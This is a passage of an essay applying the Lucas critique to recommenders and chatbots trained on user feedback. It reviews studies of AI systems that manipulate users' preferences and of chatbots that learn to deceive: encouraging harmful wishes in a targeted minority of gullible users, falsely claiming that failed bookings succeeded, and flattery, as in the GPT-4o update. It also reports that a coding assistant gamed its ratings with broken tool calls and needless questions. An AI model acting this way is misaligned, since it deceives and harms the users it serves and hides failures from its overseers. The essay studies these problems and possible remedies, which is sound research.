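Data from several designs would help the engineer estimate how the strength of habit varies with design. But that relation would have its own parameters, and the engineer would again have to assume that they hold for a design nobody has tried.

### Stable enough for the change in hand

A natural reply is that underlying preferences only have to stay fixed under the change being considered, which is all the older meaning of "structural" requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They consider it reasonable to treat preferences as static when a system deals with people over short periods and apart from their wider social context. They also think a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

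The reply refutes the claim that no prediction is safe until someone has found the bottom layer. A prediction still requires evidence that the layer it relies on is stable enough for the period being predicted. The table shows a new user of the free app under different strengths of habit.

| Strength of habit | Use in period 2 | Use in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as estimated | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |
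| 0.55 | 2.55 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 0.75 | 2.75 hours | 8 hours |

A short test is weak evidence about a permanent change. If the true strength is 0.75, a company that tests the new design for two periods will find use only 10 per cent above its forecast. It may conclude that its model still works, although use will eventually be double what the model predicts.

Small changes in taste can also add up. A platform may adjust its ranking every month and find each time that last month's model of its users still fits. After five years those users may want quite different things, even though it was nearly correct each month to assume that their tastes were stable. Parameters in macroeconomic models that were supposed to be structural have also drifted.

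The assumption of stable preferences is most plausible for small, brief and familiar changes, such as a temporary price change or a missing button, and least plausible for the influence of an assistant that someone consults every day from childhood.

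## Why a system trained on feedback may be rewarded for changing the user

In Lucas's examples, a government changes a policy for its own reasons, and people's behaviour shifts as a side effect. Training a recommender or chatbot on feedback, by contrast, involves trying many behaviours and strengthening those that bring the most clicks or the highest ratings. The system can get better feedback by serving people better, but it may also get it by changing what they like, believe or approve of. Training rewards both in the same way unless its designers make it distinguish between them.

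A system trained on feedback can be rewarded for changing its users even if nobody intends it to change them. Suppose a news site tests two versions of its recommender. One shows readers what they already like and gets 60 clicks per 100 visits. The other gradually gives readers an interest in crime stories, which are easy to supply, and after some months gets 70. If the site keeps whichever version gets more clicks, it will choose the second.

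### A reward function that the system can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. When the system takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A fixed reward function R scores each step, and training searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

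*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which includes the person as well as the world. It has five parts:

- a set of outside states s
- a set of cognitive states c (θ in the paper), which cover anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions a
- transition probabilities T(s′, c′ | s, c, a), so that an action can change the person as well as the world
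- a reward function R_c for each cognitive state, so that the same step can get different scores from the same person at different times.

A cognitive state combines things that the feedback rule keeps separate, including the person's preferences and knowledge. A change in the reward function therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person's preferences have shifted, since they may only have learned something.

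In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old views if the system then does nothing.

| Action | Score from Bob as he is now | Score from Bob once converted |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the feedback Bob gives at each step, based on his preferences at that moment. He scores the first conspiracy theory −100 and every later one +100.

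| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it shows conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the system gets the highest total by converting him. The paper calls this objective "real-time reward". Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement have a similar objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

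It is not obvious whether Bob's original views or his later ones should count. Three conspiracy theories are worth −300 by the original views and +300 by the later ones, and no policy is best by both standards. The same numbers fit Diana, a tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge but welcomes nudges once she has more energy. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, so no rule that uses only the scores can give the answer they want in both cases.

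Even if Bob minded being converted and gave the first conspiracy theory a score low enough to outweigh all the later ones, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep giving more extreme scores to outweigh the other's. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob.

Another possible reply is to treat Bob's views as part of the state of the world and give him a single reward function that covers every state, much like Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes. But the designer still has to decide how this function should score a conspiracy theory shown to Bob after he has been converted. The most natural choice is the score he would give at the time, which is the same as real-time reward.

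### How far ahead the system plans

The paper proves a more general result for simple cases in which the system can make one irreversible change to a person. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because a lasting gain, however small, eventually outweighs a one-time loss.

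How far ahead the system has to plan depends on how much people can change. Bob's conversion is immediate and complete, whereas the experiments on feeds and assistants mostly found small effects. If a converted Bob gave only 11 points a step instead of 100, converting him would increase the total reward only after more than 111 steps. Someone who uses an app every day could take that many steps within a few months, but the system would have to detect this small gain among everything else that affects that person's clicks.

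A longer planning horizon creates some incentives to influence people but removes others, so systems that consider only the next step are not necessarily the safest. Some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the site later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will use such headlines, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid them. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

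### Learning the reward first and freezing it

Another approach is to learn Bob's reward function before the system has influenced him and then keep it fixed. This is the closest equivalent to the economists' reliance on stable tastes, and it resembles training a system to pursue a fixed reward model over many steps. Under Bob's current preferences, every conspiracy theory scores −100, so the system leaves him alone.

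The result depends on when Bob's preferences are measured. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the frozen reward function gives every conspiracy theory +100, so the system keeps him as he is. If he returned to his old views by chance and wanted the conspiracy theories to stop, the system would still get its highest score by converting him again. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Its more ordinary example is a therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of a man who at first approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring his wishes later might not help, because he might by then want to stay as he is.

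A frozen reward function can also lead the system to change the person whose preferences it was based on. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step −10, but continuing to encourage him still maximises the frozen reward. His change of mind earns the assistant no reward and is only a by-product of pursuing what he first wanted.

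### Eight objectives compared

The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table shows what each would do with Bob, starting from his present views.

| Objective | Whose evaluations count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system converts him if there are at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
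| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | The system converts him, even with only one step | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system leaves him alone | Locks in early preferences and can still change people as a by-product |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and would still push the poet into poetry |
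| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system leaves him alone | May rule out nearly everything except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's present view of the next step | The system leaves him alone | Allows misleading headlines and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the state chosen | Someone has to decide which state is the right one |
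| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | The system leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective allows influence if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that no other policy beats for some versions of the person without being worse for others. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because any conspiracy theory makes things worse according to his original views.

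The paper suggests that standard RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward. A rater judges a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded her.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often it would fail in practice. The more cautious objectives also need a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a feed that always has to show something. The paper makes the problem easier than it is by assuming that designers know all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action changes them. Even so, it finds no objective that reliably avoids unwanted influence without making the system too cautious to be useful. It does not conclude that acceptable assistants are impossible, since people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

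### Simulated recommenders

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early account of the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. If developers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by modelling its users better, but also by making them more predictable or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

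Krueger and colleagues tested whether a system trained to consider only the present would ignore such opportunities. They used a simple game in which cooperating lowers the system's present score by half a point and raises its next score by a full point. A system that considers only its present score should never cooperate, and most training methods produced systems that almost never did. They then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the systems often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from its present score, but selection favoured copies that had benefited from their own earlier choices.

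They also simulated a news site whose users were programmed to become more interested in whatever topics they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and it made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change came from the more accurate recommenders. Above 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, but below that level it changed them less.

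A company that repeatedly tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the best may be running a similar selection process, even if each version is optimized only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the systems between separate copies of the environment, so that no system benefited from its own past influence. This worked well in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

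Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders that plan ahead with ones that don't, again using simulated users. They scored the items each user chose against three sets of preferences: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained a recommender to score well on all three at once.

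| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, trained on all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead for engagement alone moved users' preferences towards a single region and got the most engagement. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The third recommender got about 30 per cent less engagement but did far better by the other two standards.

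Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably. The recommender could therefore earn more reward by shifting users toward those preferences. The result shows that a recommender can find and use such an opportunity, but it doesn't show that real audiences offer one. According to the 2024 paper on changing reward functions, it is still unknown whether real recommenders have learned to shift users' preferences.

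The researchers also tested whether a developer could foresee the damage before releasing a recommender. They fitted a model to records of simulated users under earlier recommenders and used it to predict the effects of new ones. The model correctly ranked the third recommender above the second. But it understated the harm from the second, predicting a score of 8.91 on the three standards combined when the true figure was 6.33.

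Random recommendations are also an imperfect stand-in for no influence, because a random feed is another regime that people respond to, as they did in Kalra's experiment.

### Language models trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on ratings from its own users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that was already safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated their conversations with it. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process.

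| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as to use drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it at first | Leave out the risks |
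| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown most of them. Similar problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone who asks a chatbot for help with an addiction wants encouragement to use drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users and appropriate ones to nearly everyone else. It could identify the first group from their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

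To see why such a small group is enough, suppose each user gives 1 point to the kind of reply she rewards and 0 to the other kind.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.02 |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2 per cent only | 1.00 |

Training favours the third policy because the model loses no reward with the other 98 per cent of users. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with a user group in which 2 per cent were susceptible.

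Using paid raters gives some protection against this kind of targeting. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

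No real people took part, and some of the simulated feedback was deliberately artificial. In the advice setting, people who take a harmful step are pleased with it, a setup the researchers describe as unrealistic. But their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad replies. That is plausible, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that wrongly took their side.

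The simulated users followed a fixed feedback rule, so for the most part the experiment did not involve changing what anyone wanted. The model found the people and situations in which that rule rewarded bad behaviour. In the booking task, it exploited what users could not see. It also learned to influence particular decisions by discouraging users from booking or omitting the risks of a harmful step, but only within short conversations. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model to influence users in ways that raise ratings, but it is not evidence that a chatbot can gradually reshape people's preferences.

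### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after complaints of flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

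OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. A small group of ordinary users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures overlap with the feedback used as a reward in the new training, so they were unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

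The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, so the effect of training on user feedback is hard to isolate. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode doesn't show that ChatGPT changed its users' preferences. If people already like agreement, training on their ratings will produce flattery even if their tastes never change.

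The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Longer-term feedback would help if users eventually tire of flattery, as they do of misleading headlines, but it could reward flattery even more if users come to expect it.

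OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. This moves towards privileged reward, one of the eight objectives, because the company applies its own standard, which users' ratings cannot override.

### Giving no credit for changes in the user

Designers could instead let a system pursue good feedback but give it no credit for feedback it gets by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general way to do this. They call part of a situation "delicate" if what it ought to be is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

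Let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. An ordinary system chooses a to maximise the total reward U, including any reward that comes from changing Z. The path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the total reward if the system takes action a but Z develops as it would have under ā.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A man blocks the short route along a river. The long route is open, but the ice cream would melt before the robot arrived. The man's position is the delicate part.

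| Plan | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 1 | 1 |
| Push the man into the river, then take the short route | 10 | 0 |

The second plan scores 0 in the last column because the score is calculated as if the man were still on the path. The robot therefore takes the long route. If the man falls in by accident, the robot will take the short route, since it adapts to changes in his position but has no reason to cause them.

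For Bob, the default is to do nothing, which leaves his views unchanged. Three conspiracy theories then score −300 and doing nothing scores 30, so the system does nothing. A frozen reward model is a special case of this method, in which the designer assumes that the person would not have changed. The general method also allows for changes that would have happened anyway.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. The method slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some change remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations altered their interests. Removing the incentive is enough only if unintended influence is usually harmless. It would not be harmless for the would-be poet, whose assistant would still push him into a life he dislikes.

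The method also requires designers to assume a causal diagram of what affects what and to decide which parts are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender build up users' loyalty to the site, which a critic might call a habit that also deserves protection. Designers can also mark too much as delicate. If they marked a student's interest in mathematics as delicate, an AI tutor would get no credit for increasing it.

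Designers must also choose a default and work out how the person would have developed under it. Experiments alone cannot show this beyond a single step, because the calculation combines two histories that never occur together. The outside world responds to what the system did, while the person's views develop as if it had done something else. Designers can compute this in a simulation, but the result depends on how accurately the simulation models the user. If that model wrongly predicted that Bob would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway, the system would again earn 100 points for each conspiracy theory it showed him.

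## Whether retraining on new feedback solves the problem

A developer that keeps collecting feedback and refitting its model may not need to predict how users will change. When people respond differently after an update, the next round of data will reflect that. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on models that alter what they predict, describes retraining as the main response to such changes. Economic forecasters were already doing much the same when Lucas wrote his critique.

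### Forecasters who kept refitting

Lucas observed that forecasters treated the numbers in their equations as liable to change. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should have made their estimates more precise, and they often refitted important equations. When an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods in a row, they lowered its constant term by the average error before the next forecast. Because of adjustments like these, the actual forecasts from the Wharton model of the American economy were better than those from its published equations.

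Lucas did not object to this practice, since it would be foolish to keep an old equation when a new one fits better. He questioned what its success proved. To describe it, he borrowed a model from the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the parameters θ drift at random:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t+1),

where η is a new random shock in each period. A forecaster who gives most weight to recent data can then predict the next quarter well, but the drift accumulates. If θ typically moves by 0.1 in one quarter, it typically moves by 1 over 100 quarters, and the distance keeps growing. Very accurate short-run forecasts are therefore compatible with knowing almost nothing about the long run.

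Lucas thought that the parameters of economic models drifted partly because people adapted their decisions to new circumstances. They usually adapt slowly, so a forecaster who refits often can keep up. But someone choosing between two policies needs to know what effect each would have, and recent data come only from the policy in force. Lucas concluded that good short-run forecasts were no evidence that a model could compare policies. Similarly, a video site that refits its model every night may predict tomorrow's clicks well without knowing what its users would do under another ranking method.

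### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of what happens when a model is retrained repeatedly. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the numbers in a model, and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

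PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have lower loss on the data this model brings about. Retraining a stable model produces the same model.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that a developer can check stability with data from a single deployed model. To establish optimality, the developer has to know how people would respond to every alternative model. This is close to Lucas's distinction between forecasting under one policy and comparing several.

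### A taste that doubles while the errors vanish

Suppose a viewer's taste for a kind of video, in hours a week, is

taste = 1 + 0.5 × hours shown.

She would like one hour a week if the system showed her none. In each round, the system measures how much she would like and shows her that amount in the next.

| Round | Hours shown | Resulting taste | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
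| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 1.999 | 0.001 |

The error halves in every round, and her taste approaches two hours, twice what it was at the start. A model that predicts two hours is stable, because showing her two hours gives her a taste for two hours. It is also performatively optimal under squared error loss, since its error is zero. An engineer who looked only at the errors would conclude that the system had gradually learned what she likes.

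The figures would be the same for piano lessons and for gambling videos. The model would fit perfectly whether she was glad of the new interest or wished she had never acquired it. Fybish and Susnjak give a more serious example, in which a hospital's model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the hospital's records show a correct prediction.

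Developers can choose any loss in this theory, so in principle they could choose one that measures the viewer's welfare instead of prediction error. They would then have to decide whether to judge her welfare by her original taste or her new one, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

More frequent retraining would reduce the errors further. If her taste moved only a tenth of the way between refits, the error would never exceed 0.05, but she would still want 1.99 hours after 90 refits.

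### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

When the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the sensitivity. When the data move by one unit, the best model moves by at most β/γ. Here β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data change, and γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. A change of one unit in the model therefore leads to a change of at most ε × β/γ at the next refit. If this product is below 1, each update is smaller than the last.

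For squared error, β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if showing a viewer an extra hour increases the amount they prefer to watch by less than an hour.

| Taste added by each hour shown | Taste after one, two and three rounds | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Rises by 1 in every round |
| 1.5 | 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | Rises faster and faster |

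Retraining can also fail when people respond abruptly. Suppose a music service plays a song often if it predicts at least a 50 per cent chance that a listener wants to hear it. The listener tires of songs the service plays often and misses the others. Each retraining then reverses the prediction, and the new prediction is also wrong. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern to show that a stable model may not exist.

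Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption that a model's influence stays within the required limits "patently false in practice". One reason is that decisions often depend on cut-offs. Doctors may treat only patients whose predicted risk is above a certain level, and recommenders may show only the highest-scoring items. Finding a stable model can also become much harder once a model's influence passes the threshold. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is then as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game with several players, a problem the paper describes as unlikely to have an efficient solution.

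A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing at random between several models. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for convex losses, some such mixture is always stable on average, however people respond. But the number of models the developer must deploy to find this mixture grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and no method can do much better in the worst case. They note that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Real users probably respond more regularly than in the worst case, but a model with thousands of parameters could still take far too long to stabilise this way.

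The original theory also assumes that people respond only to the current model. The experiment on X suggests that earlier models also affect their behavior, because users kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them. If a developer reaches a stable model and dislikes the result, restoring the first model may therefore not undo it.

### Stable models that predict badly

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model may not be optimal. Their formula can describe a website where half the visitors are sports fans. If the site's predictions had no influence, 70 per cent of fans and 30 per cent of other visitors would click on a sports video. But for every 10 percentage points by which the site's prediction for fans exceeds 50 per cent, their click rate rises by 2 points. For every 10 points by which its prediction for other visitors falls below 50 per cent,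 their click rate falls by 2 points.

| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who click | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted as if predictions had no influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the fans' click rate by more than 6 points, but it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes individual clicks easier to predict.

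The differences here are small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models must be close together when influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart in other cases.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an extreme case in which visitors do almost exactly what a site predicts. If the site predicts a 50 per cent chance of a click or less, the true chance becomes one percentage point higher than predicted. If it predicts more than 50 per cent, the true chance becomes one point lower. A site that chooses at random between predicting 50 per cent and very slightly more will be right on average, and stable, but its squared error will be about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If it predicted that nobody would click, only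 one visitor in 100 would, and its error would fall to 0.01.

Perdomo also proves that a developer can always find predictions that are right on average, however strongly those predictions influence outcomes. This answers Morgenstern's worry that published forecasts would defeat themselves, but it doesn't help anyone choose between models. Performative optimality doesn't measure what is good for visitors either. The site could achieve the same error of 0.01 by predicting that everyone would click, because that prediction would make nearly everyone click. This is one form of the incentive to make users more predictable.

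### How far a search engine can steer clicks

How much these results matter depends on how strongly real systems influence behaviour. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced a measure of this. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that it could cause by replacing its current algorithm with another from a given set:

power = max over a of the average of |z(current) − z(a)|,

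where z is an outcome such as whether a person clicks on a particular result, and a is an alternative algorithm. Using another team's data on search advertising, the paper estimated that moving an advert from the second position to the first raised its clicks by 21 per cent, from a base of 2.3 clicks per 100 displays.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how ranking affects clicks in ordinary web searches. They gave 85 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged some pages of search results before they appeared. Over five months, it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

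People clicked on Google's top result 43 per cent of the time when it was in first place. This fell to 24 per cent when the extension swapped the result with the second one, and to about 16 per cent when it was swapped with the third. Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is therefore at least 27 percentage points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the order would have no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks.

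In every arrangement, the result placed first received the most clicks. The researchers conclude that all these rankings were close to performatively stable. An engineer who reordered the results by average clicks would have little reason to change whichever arrangement the site already used.

When the extension randomly swapped results, Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. This suggests that Google's order reflects relevance better than the swapped orders do. Data from one arrangement alone would not have shown this.

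The researchers had approached the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places. The experiment also measured immediate responses to single searches. People may click on the first result because they see it first or trust Google's judgement, and both can happen without a change in what they want.

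### What developers can learn from altered data

Developers often try a model on some users before releasing it to everyone. If those users react to the model, their data may become a poor guide to other people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this could matter. In the worst case, people in the trial behave as the model predicts, and everyone else does the opposite.

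The researchers illustrated their results with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The records of 1,816 people, about 3 per cent, changed within 14 days, and the researchers treated these changes as responses to a model that assigned people to job training. They could then guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the retrained model's error in the wider population would be at most 0.3 higher than its error on the altered data. For comparison, always predicting a 50 per cent chance gives an error of 0.69.

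The limited sample size accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.3, and the altered records accounted for the other 0.29. More data of the same kind would therefore hardly have improved the guarantee. The true error may be much smaller, because the calculation allows for the worst possible response.

Rodemann and colleagues found that retraining on altered data weakens these guarantees but also provides evidence about how people respond. They recommend keeping the original model and using the later rounds to estimate the change it will cause. In the viewer example, two rounds are enough. Showing her one hour produced a taste for 1.5 hours, and showing her 1.5 hours produced a taste for 1.75. An engineer who kept both records could infer that each hour shown adds half an hour to her taste, and that she would want one hour if shown none. An engineer who kept only the latest model would lose this information.

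The estimate is less reliable if her taste is also changing for other reasons. If the second round took place in December, the holidays might explain part of the rise. Showing randomly chosen viewers different amounts at the same time would separate the two influences.

Even then, the estimated response might change under a new design, which is also a risk with structural models. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns against expecting models of change over time to escape Lucas's argument, because the models he criticised already described change over time.

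### Errors that retraining can fix

Retraining works best against staleness, which occurs when the world changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Viewers hear about new films and lose interest in old news, so a recommender that never learned from new data would soon be out of date. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, studied systems that face both kinds of change at once. They write the data in round t as a mixture,

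D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where D(θ) responds to the model, P_t changes for outside reasons, and α_t is the weight of the outside part. They prove that retraining keeps up if outside changes are gradual and the model's influence is not too strong. It can do badly when outside changes are rapid and unpredictable, because each new model is fitted to conditions that have already passed.

Retraining is less likely to push the hours shown up without limit when more of the data come from people the model doesn't influence. Suppose some viewers want one hour of a certain kind of content, plus 1.5 hours for each hour they are shown. If the system learned only from them, the hours shown would keep growing with each retraining. If it also learns from an equal number of viewers who always want one hour, the average viewer wants 1 + 0.75 × hours shown, and retraining settles at four hours.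 The influenced viewers then want seven hours and the others want one, so the model predicts the average correctly but is three hours off for every viewer.

Retraining can also correct mistakes that users notice. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so these ratings help identify failed answers. Some developers now learn from users several times a day. Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on people's reactions to its work and produces a new version every five hours. The company explains that it is much easier to simulate the computer an assistant works on than the person using it.

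According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, this training made Composer's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to survive and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. Both changes plausibly reflect real improvement, since programmers can often tell whether code works. But Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making broken requests to its software tools, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. More frequent training lets a developer correct such tricks more often, but it also gives the model more chances to learn them.

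Ratings are less useful when people can't recognise a mistake, as in the political persuasion experiments. The viewer whose taste has doubled has no mistake to report, because her feed now matches what she wants. A developer could detect part of the change by keeping a random group of similar viewers at one hour a week, because their taste would stay at 1.5 hours while hers rose to two.

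## How well structural models have predicted behaviour after a change

A developer can build a structural model to try to predict how users will change, instead of waiting for them to change and then refitting. Economists have worked this way since the 1970s, so there is a long record to check. A fair test is to fit a structural model and a reduced-form model to data from before a change and compare how well they predict what people do afterwards.

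A well-known test case in macroeconomics is October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, changed its procedures and began to raise interest rates much more aggressively in response to inflation. If Lucas was right, equations fitted to earlier data should have failed after 1979, and models that represent people's expectations should have held up better.

### The American economy after 1979

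*Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compares a reduced-form model with structural models. In the reduced-form model, inflation depends on its values over the past year and on the output gap, the percentage by which output differs from its sustainable level. The output gap depends on its own past values and on interest rates. In the structural models, which economists had derived from the decisions of firms and households, inflation and output depend on what people expect next quarter, and people have rational expectations.

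Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model to data from 1966 to the third quarter of 1979 and used it to predict every quarter through 1997. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the actual figures after the change, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Inflation | Output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced form | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Structural | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| Structural, with shocks that persist from quarter to quarter | 0.64 | 0.11 |

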